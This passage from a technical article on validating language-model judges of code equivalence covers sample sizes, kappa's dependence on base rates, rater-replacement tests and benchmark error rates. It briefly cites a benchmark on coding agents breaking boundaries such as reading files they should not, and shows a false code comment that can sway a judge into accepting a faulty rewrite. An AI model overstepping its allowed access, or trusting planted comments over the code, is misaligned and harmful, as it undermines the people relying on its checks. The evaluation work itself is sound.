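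These intervals assume that every pair really tested the judge, but pairs with identical syntax trees do not, because a two-line script can accept them. The finished evaluation set contains only pairs with identical trees. Xie and colleagues drew their 20 before the final filtering, so the sample could also include real rewrites. They do not report how many of the 13 accepted pairs had identical trees. If ten did, only three accepted pairs were real rewrites, and three correct out of three is consistent with a precision as low as 29%. If all 13 did, the study contains no evidence about accepting real rewrites.

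The sample also came from the evaluation set's pool, but only the training set relies on GPT-4o's equivalence verdicts, for roughly 1,350 functions. Even if all 13 accepted pairs were real rewrites and the two pools are alike, the interval is consistent with up to about 330 of those functions behaving differently from their originals. The true number may well be far smaller, but 20 pairs are too few to show that.

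### How many labels are enough

Suppose a team wants to show that at least 95% of the items its judge accepts are correct. It labels a random sample of *n* accepted items and finds no errors. If the judge's precision (the share of accepted items that are correct) were only 95%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So 59 accepted items with no errors support a precision of at least 95%, with one-sided 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 29 items for a precision of 90% and 299 for 99%.

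Requiring zero errors often fails good judges. A judge with a true precision of 99% has only a 55% chance of making no errors on 59 items. Allowing one or two errors makes the result depend less on luck but requires more labels.

| Errors allowed | Accepted items to label | Chance that a 99% precise judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it begins with 59 items, finds an error and then moves to the next row, a bad judge has a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds. At ten minutes per item, two raters need about 20 hours in total for 59 items and 41 hours for 124.

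Estimating the false-acceptance rate takes many more labelled pairs than estimating precision, because only pairs that truly behave differently count towards it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a study needs 59 such pairs, and the judge must accept none of them. If 5% of the rewrites in a pool are faulty, a random sample would need about 1,180 pairs to contain that many.

### Ten acceptances and ten rejections

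For the test check, Xie and colleagues randomly picked ten sets of tests that GPT-4o had accepted and ten that it had rejected. Nine of the accepted sets were good, which gives a precision of 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 55% to 99.7%. Four of the rejected sets were also good (40%, interval 12% to 74%).

GPT-4o accepted 9 of the 13 good sets in the sample, or 69%. But its recall, the share of all good tests that it accepts, again depends on what share of the full pool it accepts. If that share is *q*, accepted good tests make up 0.9*q* of the pool and rejected good tests make up 0.4(1 − *q*).

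recall = 0.9*q* / (0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*))

For *q* = 0.8 this is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. For *q* = 0.2 it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32), or 36%. The other measures change too.

| | Sample as drawn | Judge accepts 80% | Judge accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| False-acceptance rate | 14% | 40% | 4% |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 84% | 66% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

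The precision measured on the sample also describes GPT-4o's performance on RepoST's own pool, but the other figures do so only if GPT-4o accepted half of that pool. Xie and colleagues do not report what share it accepted. Anyone running such a pipeline can find this share by counting the verdicts.

The reweighted figures are still rough because they rest on ten items per group. The interval for the share of good tests among the rejections runs from 12% to 74%, and across that interval, recall at 20% acceptance falls from 65% to 23%. At 23% recall, the filter would reject more than three quarters of the good tests.

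### Why kappa depends on the pool

Kappa is meant to prevent a judge from scoring well just by giving the common answer, but this also makes the score depend on the base rate, which is the share of good items in the pool. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones has 90% raw agreement in every pool, but its kappa changes with the base rate.

| Good items in the pool | Cohen's kappa | Precision |
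|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.59 | 98.8% |
| 99% | 0.14 | 99.9% |

The judge is the same in all four rows. Its kappa is 0.59 both in a pool where half of its acceptances are wrong and in one where almost none are. In the last row, kappa is low enough to suggest a poor judge, although nearly everything it accepts is good. Almost everything in that pool was already good before filtering, so the judge can improve it only slightly.

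The low values come from *p*ₑ. When nearly all items have the same label, two raters agree on most of them by chance, so a few disagreements can bring kappa down to around zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox in 1990. The paradox is common in evaluations of code agents, where the behaviour of interest is often rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which looks for boundary violations by coding agents, the judge Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human raters on violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types of violation that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the negative values mostly to this rarity. With so few examples, the values are weak evidence of whether the judge can recognise those violations.

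Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose validation sets are skewed by design, reports raw agreement with two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which do not drop sharply when one label dominates. However, both can be high even when the judge cannot tell good items from bad. For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so a judge that accepts everything in a pool with 99% good items gets a PABAK of 0.98, while its kappa is 0. Publishing the four counts is better because readers can use them to compute whichever measure they prefer.

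Raw agreement alone is also a poor guide. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide whether coding projects broke explicit rules. The model agreed with the majority of the human reviewers in 85.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71. These two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 49%, which is what we would expect if roughly half the cases were violations. If the model and the reviewers had each found no violation in 90% of cases, 85% agreement would have meant a kappa of only 0.17.

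Published figures for raw agreement and kappa can also differ because they cover different items, in which case they aren't comparable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. But they put chance agreement there at about one third, and with that value 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the cases that humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

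The correction for chance is easier to interpret on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.31, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 95.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.88. Norman and colleagues also found that measuring a judge's agreement with itself can't replace checking it against labels. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29.

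### Equal kappas, opposite errors

Even in a single pool, kappa does not distinguish the two kinds of error. Suppose two judges see the same 100 pairs, 50 of which are equivalent.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs accepted | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Different pairs accepted | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 71% | 100% |

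The strict judge suits RepoST much better, while the lenient one may be preferable for warnings in a code editor.

A correlation between scores can hide even more completely that a judge errs mostly in one direction. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than humans do. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Correlation measures whether the judge ranks the answers as people do, but a filter also needs its cut-off to be in the right place.

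### Human agreement as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.50 could mean that the judge is bad or that people also disagree on the question. Researchers usually check by measuring how well the human raters agree with one another. In RepoST, the raters' kappa was 0.918 for equivalence and 0.775 for tests. GPT-4o's 0.89 on equivalence is close to the human figure, but its 0.50 on tests is well below the human 0.775.

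This comparison slightly favors the judge, because the human figures compare individuals with each other, while the judge's figures compare GPT-4o with one combined label, presumably the majority vote. A majority label from three raters varies less than a single rater's labels, so it is easier to agree with. Han and colleagues address this by computing the judge's kappa with each human separately and averaging the results. Their human baseline was 0.801, from 1,994 answers that three experts each compared with a correct answer.

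The published kappas for RepoST allow a rough version of the same comparison. They match the values of Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, if one rater dissented on one of the 20 functions and on three of the 20 sets of tests. In that case, two humans agreed on average on 97% of the functions, and GPT-4o agreed with a given human on 93%. Two humans agreed on 90% of the sets of tests, and GPT-4o agreed with a given human on 70% to 77%. The difference on equivalence is less than one function out of 20. The difference on tests is large enough to take seriously, though 20 sets is a small sample.

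A judge should not have to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) applied this standard to four models that labelled programmers' comments on vulnerable code, for example by whether a comment mentioned a possible exploit. The target for each model was how well the human annotator it would replace agreed with a reviewer. The models' accuracy was above 75%, but it fell to about half that after correction for chance, because most labels do not apply to most comments. Camporese and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably replace a person.

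### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Comparing two kappas by eye doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable or whether the sample is large enough to detect it. Two statistical tests give a pass-or-fail result for the comparison.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the model represents a group of raters as well as one of its members does. At least three people label the same items. The test then works as follows:

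1. Leave out one rater. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the model, and how many agree with the person left out.
2. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled, such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
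4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. They applied it to six models and ten datasets of text and images. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Nearly every model failed when the margin was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

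RepoST's equivalence items show how this can happen. With the votes inferred above, GPT-4o falls behind two of the raters on one item each and is level with the third overall. It beats all three and passes if the graduate students count as experts, with a margin of 0.2, but beats none and fails if they count as skilled raters, with a margin of 0.15. Neither result is valid, because 20 items are too few for the statistical test in step 3, but a study just above the minimum could be equally sensitive to the choice of margin.

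The newer AltRA-Test (Omar, Dror and colleagues, *ALTRA-TEST*, 2026) removes some of these choices. It measures how much agreement on a panel of humans changes when the model replaces one of them. Each repetition draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures the change in agreement using Krippendorff's alpha. The test runs several hundred repetitions, and the model passes if it increases the humans' disagreement by at most 10% (the default limit) in at least about 95% of them.

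Different people can label different items as long as each item has at least three labels, which suits large projects in which nobody labels everything. In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the right answers, using 100 items passed 88% of the models that were better than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Yes-or-no labels need more items than labels with several categories. On 20 real datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method. The results depended more on the task than on the model. Neither test's datasets resemble pairs of functions, so a model's pass on those datasets is little reason to expect it to pass on function pairs.

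AltRA-Test allows a smaller margin when humans agree more, so it is very strict when they hardly ever disagree. On RepoST's equivalence items, human disagreement is about 0.08, so the limit is about 0.09. Replacing one of the three human annotators with GPT-4o raises disagreement to about 0.13, above the limit. GPT-4o would fail because of one false rejection, the less harmful kind of error for RepoST.

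Both tests treat a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad, so passing doesn't show that a judge has high precision. When most pairs have the same label, the 2025 test can pass a useless judge. Suppose 95 of 100 pairs are equivalent and three raters label all of them correctly. A judge that always answers "equivalent" does as well as each rater on 95 pairs and worse on five. It passes even with the strictest suggested margin, 0.1, although it filters out nothing. Calderon and colleagues found something similar in their experiments. Human raters gave the top score 89% of the time on one quality of text summaries, and the only model that did well was a small one, Mistral, which also gave mostly top scores. The paper proposes giving more weight to items with rare labels. AltRA-Test would reject the always-accepting judge, because its measure corrects for chance and it allows no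 margin when the humans agree perfectly.

A model can also pass the 2025 test without being good if the human annotators are careless. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the humans agreed and to use a smaller margin if they agreed poorly. Omar and colleagues advise against using AltRA-Test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

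The more basic problem for code is that both replacement tests use human labels as the right answer. Omar and colleagues write that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human annotators, and they contrast the tasks it is meant for with checking whether code runs. If a witness test or a correct implementation can settle an item, it should supply the label, and the judge should be scored against that label using the error rates above. The replacement tests are useful for questions that running the code leaves open, such as whether an input is valid or whether a set of tests is trivial. For these questions, a pass only means that the model could stand in for one more rater of the same kind, so it does not justify keeping a function on the model's label alone if one graduate student's label would not be enough.

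## How often equivalence judges are wrong, and on what code

GPT-o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, misjudged 3% of the pairs in one equivalence benchmark and 18% of those in part of another. Both benchmarks posed the same question about different code. Judges do well when someone has made a small edit to a short function, and much worse when two people have solved the same problem separately. An error rate is therefore useful only with a description of the code pairs it was measured on.

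Three benchmarks cover most of this range. SeqCoBench, from *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024), pairs short Python functions with edited copies. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds code that compilers and optimisers have rewritten. PolyHuman, from Sun and colleagues, pairs contest solutions by different programmers.

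| | SeqCoBench | EquiBench | PolyHuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | C, GPU code, assembly, Python | C++, Java, Python |
| Equivalent pair | function and harmless edit | program and optimised version, or two accepted solutions | two accepted solutions |
| Non-equivalent pair | function and harmful edit | depends on the category | accepted and failed solution |
| Average length | 8 lines | 14 to 541 lines | 35 to 110 lines |

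### Short functions with small edits

Maveli and colleagues made 14,572 pairs of functions by automatically editing code from MBPP, a collection of short Python functions for beginners. Harmless edits rename a variable, add code that never runs, swap the two sides of a comparison or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Harmful edits replace `+` with `-`, `True` with `False`, or `and` with `or`.

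In 2024, only one of eight open language models beat the best simple measure of text similarity on these pairs. The score was average precision, which is higher when equivalent pairs are ranked above the others. A random ranking would score about 42. The text-similarity measures scored 48 to 55, CodeLlama 13B scored 71, and the other seven models scored 34 to 51.

Newer models judge nearly all pairs of this kind correctly. GPT-o4-mini was right on 97% of a random sample of 500. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by applying up to five edits to one function, at most one of them harmful. On 4,500 such pairs, half of them equivalent, Qwen3-235B was right 99.7% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 98.2%.

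These scores depend on telling the model to reason before it answers. Without that instruction, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 98% after one edit to 79% after five. With it, the number of edits had almost no effect on accuracy.

A model can also give the right verdict without identifying what changed the code's behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B gave the right verdict on 94.7% of the pairs. But when Saghatchian and colleagues showed it non-equivalent pairs and asked it to pick the edit responsible from a list, it was right only 54.4% of the time. Its explanation of a rejection could therefore mislead someone trying to repair the code.

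Small edits are harder to judge in larger programs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) found that simple edits to contest solutions significantly lowered the accuracy of the models of the time, and that training on edited examples recovered some of the loss. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained on pairs of a program and one of its mutants did better than larger models that were only prompted. However, the 4,390 pairs come from only 37 programs, so a trained model might do worse on unfamiliar code.

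### Code that an optimiser has rewritten

EquiBench has 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories of 400, and half the pairs in each category are equivalent. Li and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 on it.

| Category | What differs in an equivalent pair | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | a compiler's analysis removed code that never runs | 47.9% | 68.8% |
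| GPU programs | a compiler arranged the same computation differently | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | an optimiser found other instructions and proved them equivalent | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Contest Python | the algorithm | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Contest Python | variable names | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Contest Python | both | 67.0% | 83.2% |

The scores are now out of date, but the direction of the errors is still informative. On GPU programs, o3-mini, the best model overall, accepted only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs and rejected 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. GPT-4o accepted none of the 200 equivalent GPU pairs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting, which changes the loops and memory use so much that the two versions look unrelated.

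The non-equivalent GPU pairs came from different computations, so o3-mini's high rejection rate does not show that it could find subtle faults in GPU code. Li and colleagues tried a subtler case with a program that multiplies a matrix by a vector. In the optimised version, many threads copy a block of numbers into shared memory, wait for each other, use the block, and wait again before loading the next one. The model correctly accepted this version. They then removed one of the two waits. If the wait after copying is missing, a thread can read a number that another thread has not written yet, and if the wait after use is missing, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one has not finished using.

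The model accepted both faulty versions, each missing a single line of synchronisation, although it rejected most of the correct GPU rewrites. After a hint that synchronisation was missing, it rejected both and explained why. A test run might also miss this fault, because it appears only when the threads run in certain orders.

In the C category, many models did worse than chance. Always giving the same answer would score exactly 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5%, so it accepted non-equivalent pairs more often than equivalent ones.

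The scores on contest code are less certain, because Kachroo and colleagues refuted 111 of the 200 "equivalent" labels in the category where the algorithms differ. If they are right, a perfect judge would score only 72% against the published labels, so o3-mini's 84.2% is too high. The model disagreed with only 63 labels in that category, so it must have judged at least 48 of the 111 refuted pairs equivalent even though they give different results when run.

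The audit's system, running on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, failed to confirm the published label on 230 of 1,200 contest pairs. Execution showed that the label was wrong in 216 of these cases. That leaves at most 14 known errors by the system, though it may also have agreed with labels that were wrong.

### Contest solutions by different programmers

PolyHuman draws on CodeContests, a public collection of correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems. For each of 5,035 problems, Sun and colleagues sampled two accepted solutions and one failed solution in each of C++, Java and Python. These form 15 kinds of pair, six equivalent and nine not, within and across languages. Nine models judged 500 pairs of each kind. The prompt included the problem statement and asked for a yes or no answer.

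The next table gives the results for seven of the models on same-language pairs. Each range covers the three languages, and the last column gives accuracy on the EquiBench pairs with different algorithms.

| Judge | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | EquiBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 80–84% | 7–17% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 6–9% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50–60% | 29–35% | 71% |
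| CodeLlama-13B | 30–53% | 24–48% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 93–96% | 54% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 96–99% | 94–99% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 97–98% | 51% |

The last three models judge nearly every pair equivalent. On a balanced benchmark this gives an accuracy of about 50%, the same as random guessing, but guessing would remove half of the faulty rewrites from a pool, while Mistral-7B would remove 2–3% of them. CodeLlama-13B has almost the same EquiBench score as CodeLlama-7B, but it mostly errs by judging equivalent pairs to be different.

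GPT-o4-mini was the best of the nine, but it did much worse here than on SeqCoBench. It wrongly rejected 16–20% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 7–17% of the non-equivalent pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater variety of independently written code. But the programs are also longer and solve harder problems, and some labels are wrong, so human authorship may not be the main reason.

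GPT-o4-mini judged equivalence about as well across languages as within one. Across languages, it accepted 81–85% of equivalent pairs and 7–13% of non-equivalent ones. Two independent solutions to a contest problem already differ so much that changing the language seems to add little difficulty. Results could differ for line-by-line translations, where the language is the main difference.

### Difficulty, length and similarity

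On harder problems, GPT-o4-mini both rejected more equivalent pairs and accepted more non-equivalent ones. From the easiest problems to the hardest, its acceptance rate fell from 83% to 54% for equivalent pairs and rose from 5.5% to 33% for non-equivalent pairs. In a pool where half the pairs are equivalent, the share of accepted pairs that are actually equivalent would fall from 94% to 62%.

The rates for the hardest problems are rough. They equal 13/24 and 8/24, so that group may contain only 24 pairs of each kind. If so, the true false-acceptance rate could be from about 16% to 55%. The trend across all difficulty levels is much more certain.

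Length seemed to matter only for non-equivalent pairs, which GPT-o4-mini accepted more often when the programs were longer. The model accepted both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs more often when the programs looked alike, which made it more accurate on equivalent pairs and less accurate on non-equivalent ones. This held when similarity was measured with CodeBLEU, which compares the structure of code as well as its wording, but not clearly when only wording was compared. Some of the reported correlations are as high as 0.87, but their p-values imply that they compare about ten groups of pairs rather than individual pairs. The correlations therefore show that acceptance rises steadily with similarity, but not by how much.

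These factors overlap, since harder problems tend to need longer programs. Sun and colleagues separated them by fitting a logistic regression to 2,969 same-language verdicts. The regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of a "yes" when the others stay the same. Its coefficients give the following acceptance rates if each numerical factor is measured in standard deviations, as the size of the coefficients suggests.

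| Pair | Accepted if equivalent | Accepted if not |
|---|---|---|
| C++, average in other respects | 86% | 12% |
| The same, but one standard deviation more difficult | 81% | 18% |
| The same, but one standard deviation more similar | 88% | 15% |
| The same, but in Python | 79% | 8% |

Whether two programs are actually equivalent has by far the largest effect on GPT-o4-mini's verdict, so the model is not simply measuring resemblance. It is slightly more likely to judge programs equivalent when they are more similar, and less likely when they are in Python. Of these factors, only difficulty makes it more likely both to accept programs that behave differently and to reject equivalent ones.

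Length had no significant effect of its own in the regression. However, the regression estimates one effect of length for both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so an effect limited to non-equivalent pairs might not show up. GPT-o4-mini may still overlook more differences in long programs just because there is more to read.

### The same question three times

Sun and colleagues also ran GPT-o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs from 60 problems. Its answer changed between runs on 162 pairs (18%). It was wrong at least twice on 81 of the 900 pairs, so a majority vote gave the wrong verdict. These were 46 of the 540 non-equivalent pairs (8.5%) and 35 of the 360 equivalent ones (9.7%).

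In the main experiment, with one run per pair, the average error rates over all 15 kinds were higher, at 10% for non-equivalent pairs and 17.5% for equivalent ones. Voting probably explains some of the difference. The rest may be due to the choice of problems, since the three-run experiment covered only 60 of them. A pair that gets different answers in three runs is a good candidate for a human check.

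Sun and colleagues gave the 81 pairs to GPT-o4-mini again with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its answers matched the label in all three runs for nine pairs, which left 72 to analyse. They also gave those 72 to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models matched the label on 19 pairs, only Opus on 17, only Gemini on 12, and neither on 24.

These results do not give an error rate for Opus or Gemini, because Sun and colleagues chose pairs on which GPT-o4-mini had failed. The 24 pairs that all three models missed may not all be model errors. The four groups add up to 72, which suggests that they are the analysed cases, 17 of which had wrong labels. If all 17 are among the 24, the three models share only seven genuine errors.

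### What went wrong

Sun and colleagues read the code and the model's reasoning for each of the 72 cases and assigned a cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missed a detail of the execution, such as an update to a variable | 21 |
| Recognised a similar approach and stopped before comparing behaviour | 11 |
| Misread the property that decides equivalence | 6 |
| Misunderstood a language feature or library function | 11 |
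| Lacked the mathematics or the algorithm | 5 |
| Used the wrong definition of equivalence | 1 |
| The label was wrong, not the model | 17 |

In one false acceptance, the judge missed a detail in two programs that collect the prime divisors of pairs of numbers. The functions below are a simplified illustration that uses a single number.

```python
def divisors_a(x):
    found = set()
    d = 2
    while d * d <= x:
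        if x % d == 0:
            found.add(d)
        d += 1
    return found

def divisors_b(x):
    found = set()
    d = 2
    while d * d <= x:
        while x % d == 0:
            found.add(d)
            x //= d
        d += 1
    if x > 1:
        found.add(x)
    return found
```

Both try every `d` up to the square root of `x` and record those that divide it. For 12, both return 2 and 3, but tracing them for 10 exposes a difference. `divisors_a` returns only 2, while `divisors_b` divides 10 by 2, is left with 5 and records that too. In the contest pair, GPT-o4-mini correctly described both programs as searching for candidate prime divisors but missed that only one of them divides out the factors it finds.

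In one false rejection, the model compared two programs that count pairs of numbers by moving pointers along a list. The pointers move left in one program and right in the other, and the model took this as evidence that the results differ. The pointers also move in opposite directions in these two functions, which count how many pairs of numbers in a sorted list have a sum within a limit.

```python
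def count_left(a, limit):
    total, j = 0, len(a) - 1
    for i in range(len(a)):
        while j >= 0 and a[i] + a[j] > limit:
            j -= 1
        total += j + 1
    return total

def count_right(a, limit):
    total, j = 0, 0
    for i in reversed(range(len(a))):
        while j < len(a) and a[i] + a[j] <= limit:
            j += 1
        total += j
    return total
```

Because the list is in ascending order, the partners that fit a given number are the first few in the list, and a larger number never has more of them than a smaller one. `count_left` goes from the smallest number to the largest, so the boundary between partners that fit and those that don't can only move left, while in `count_right`, which goes from the largest to the smallest, it can only move right. Both functions get the same count for each number. For `[1, 2, 4]` and a limit of 5, both return 6, counting the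 two orders of a pair separately and allowing a number to pair with itself.

Requiring a witness test would probably have caught this false rejection, because no such test exists. Other errors came from mistakes about library behavior. In one case, GPT-o4-mini treated Java's `binarySearch` as returning a particular position when a value occurs several times in an array, but the method may return any of the matching positions.

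The exact counts are uncertain. A second researcher checked every classification, but the team did not measure how often two people working independently would choose the same cause. Also, the reasoning a model writes may not be the real reason for its verdict.

In all 17 cases with wrong labels, the model had rejected a pair labelled "equivalent". In 13 of them, the contest problem allowed several correct answers, so two accepted programs could print different ones. In the other four, the contest's tests had missed a real difference. Without these cases, at most 18 of the 35 false rejections remain, or about 5% of the equivalent pairs, while the false-acceptance rate stays at 8.5%. GPT-o4-mini's false-acceptance rate on these 900 pairs is therefore higher than its false-rejection rate, although it was lower before the correction. The gap may be larger still, because the researchers did not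 check labels that the model agreed with.

### Newer models on Java methods

In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, on 86 pairs of Java methods, half of them equivalent. Three human reviewers had compared the methods, and the researchers kept a pair only if running it on two sets of generated tests confirmed the reviewers' label. GPT-5.6-Sol made one error and Kimi-K3 made four.

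| Judge | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42 of 43 | 0 of 43 |
| Kimi-K3 | 42 of 43 | 3 of 43 |

These results are much better than GPT-o4-mini's on PolyHuman, but the sample is small. Zero false acceptances in 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The pairs may also be unusually easy. Fang and colleagues could confirm only 159 of the 852 pairs that the reviewers had called non-equivalent. Some of the others may have had wrong labels, but some probably differ only on inputs that the tests did not reach. The selection removed these pairs, although a judge is most useful for finding differences that tests miss.

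Fang and colleagues then joined several methods into longer programs, with each method receiving the previous one's output. In a non-equivalent pair, only one method differed. With ten methods, GPT-5.6-Sol still rejected 99% of the non-equivalent pairs but accepted only 46% of the equivalent ones. Kimi-K3 rejected 94% and accepted 51%.

The drop is too large to be explained by independent mistakes on the separate methods. If GPT-5.6-Sol independently accepted each equivalent method with a probability of 42/43, it would accept all ten 79% of the time. Fang and colleagues point out that a judge can reject a pair after finding one difference, but to accept it must check every method and how they work together. The limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer may also have contributed, because an answer that ran out counted as wrong. The limit probably affected equivalent pairs more, since checking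 all ten methods takes longer than finding one difference.

Models also make the opposite error, accepting code that is not equivalent, when they do not check everything. In *ScratchLens* (2026), Kimi K2.6 judged altered programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for children. It scored 97.7% overall but accepted eight pairs that were not equivalent. *ScratchLens* concludes that models can often point out a difference but cannot check a program exhaustively enough to certify that there is none.

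The results on long programs are a reason to judge bulk rewrites one function at a time where possible. On long chains of methods, a judge like GPT-5.6-Sol would reject about half of the good rewrites.

### From contest code to ordinary refactoring

Contest programs are a convenient source of pairs because each one is complete, reads input and prints an answer, and its problem statement specifies which inputs are valid. An ordinary function may depend on helpers, change shared data, raise errors that its callers handle, or be called with only some of the inputs its code allows. PolyHuman does not test whether a judge detects changes in any of these.

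The pairs also differ from refactorings. A rewritten function usually keeps much of the original's structure, while two contest solutions may share only the task. Since GPT-o4-mini accepted similar programs more readily, it would probably reject fewer correct refactorings than correct contest solutions, but it might also accept more faulty refactorings. A failed contest solution may use the wrong method, whereas a faulty refactoring often differs from the original in a single detail, as `top_b` does at `n = 0`.

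Gheyi and colleagues provide the closest evidence on real refactoring faults. The two main models they tested accepted 4–5% of the rewrites that compiled but changed behaviour. That is lower than GPT-o4-mini's rate on PolyHuman, but the programs were at most 28 lines long and one of the models was newer, so the comparison doesn't show that refactorings are easier to judge.

Memorisation could make the results on either kind of code look too good. CodeContests is public, and Sun and colleagues think the models had probably seen its solutions in training. If so, GPT-o4-mini's error rates would be higher on private code of the same difficulty.

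## What sways a verdict besides behaviour

A comment doesn't affect what code does, but it can change a judge's verdict. Suppose the faulty rewrite of `top` arrives like this:

```python
def top_b(scores, n):
    # n = 0 returns an empty list, as before
    return sorted(scores)[-n:][::-1]
```

The comment is false, because `top_b` returns every score when `n` is 0. A judge will reject the function if it traces the code, but will accept it if it relies on the comment. Variable names, the order of the programs and the wording of the question can also change verdicts.

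In most studies of these influences, the judge sees one function and a written description, and decides whether the function does what the description requires. The error rates from these studies don't apply directly to comparing two functions, and there is less evidence about that task.

### Eight judges and 2,686 functions

Crupi and colleagues tested eight models that are now several generations old: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, and three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama. Each model judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. The researchers removed problems with faulty tests and used the test results for the remaining problems as labels. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge of the eight.

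| GPT-4-turbo | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functions accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Correct functions rejected | 28% | 54% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.10 |

In Python, the judge accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was weak evidence that a function was correct. The results were similar for the 138 problems that need only the standard library, so missing context was not the main reason for the small gap.

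The researchers read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each model. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for null that the description asked for. In 32%, it missed that the function had to use particular objects from the surrounding project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was that the judge invented faults, either by criticising statements that were not in the function or by saying that a requirement was missing when the code met it. In another 19%, it misread a statement. Some judges also rejected correct code for being inefficient.

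Crupi and colleagues also report that all eight judges undervalued human-written code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests. They measure bias as the share of functions the judge accepts minus the share that pass. This can never be positive for the human-written functions, because they all pass, so it is unfair to compare it with the result for model-written code, much of which fails. Going by the published figures, GPT-4-turbo rejected about a fifth of the correct model-written Java functions, so a gap remains when only correct code is compared. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. Difficulty could also explain the gap, because the human solutions cover every problem, while the models' correct solutions probably come mostly from the easier ones.

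In one experiment, researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted. They made two new versions of each, one with a small bug and one with an edit that didn't change its behaviour, such as a renamed variable, an unused statement or a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop.

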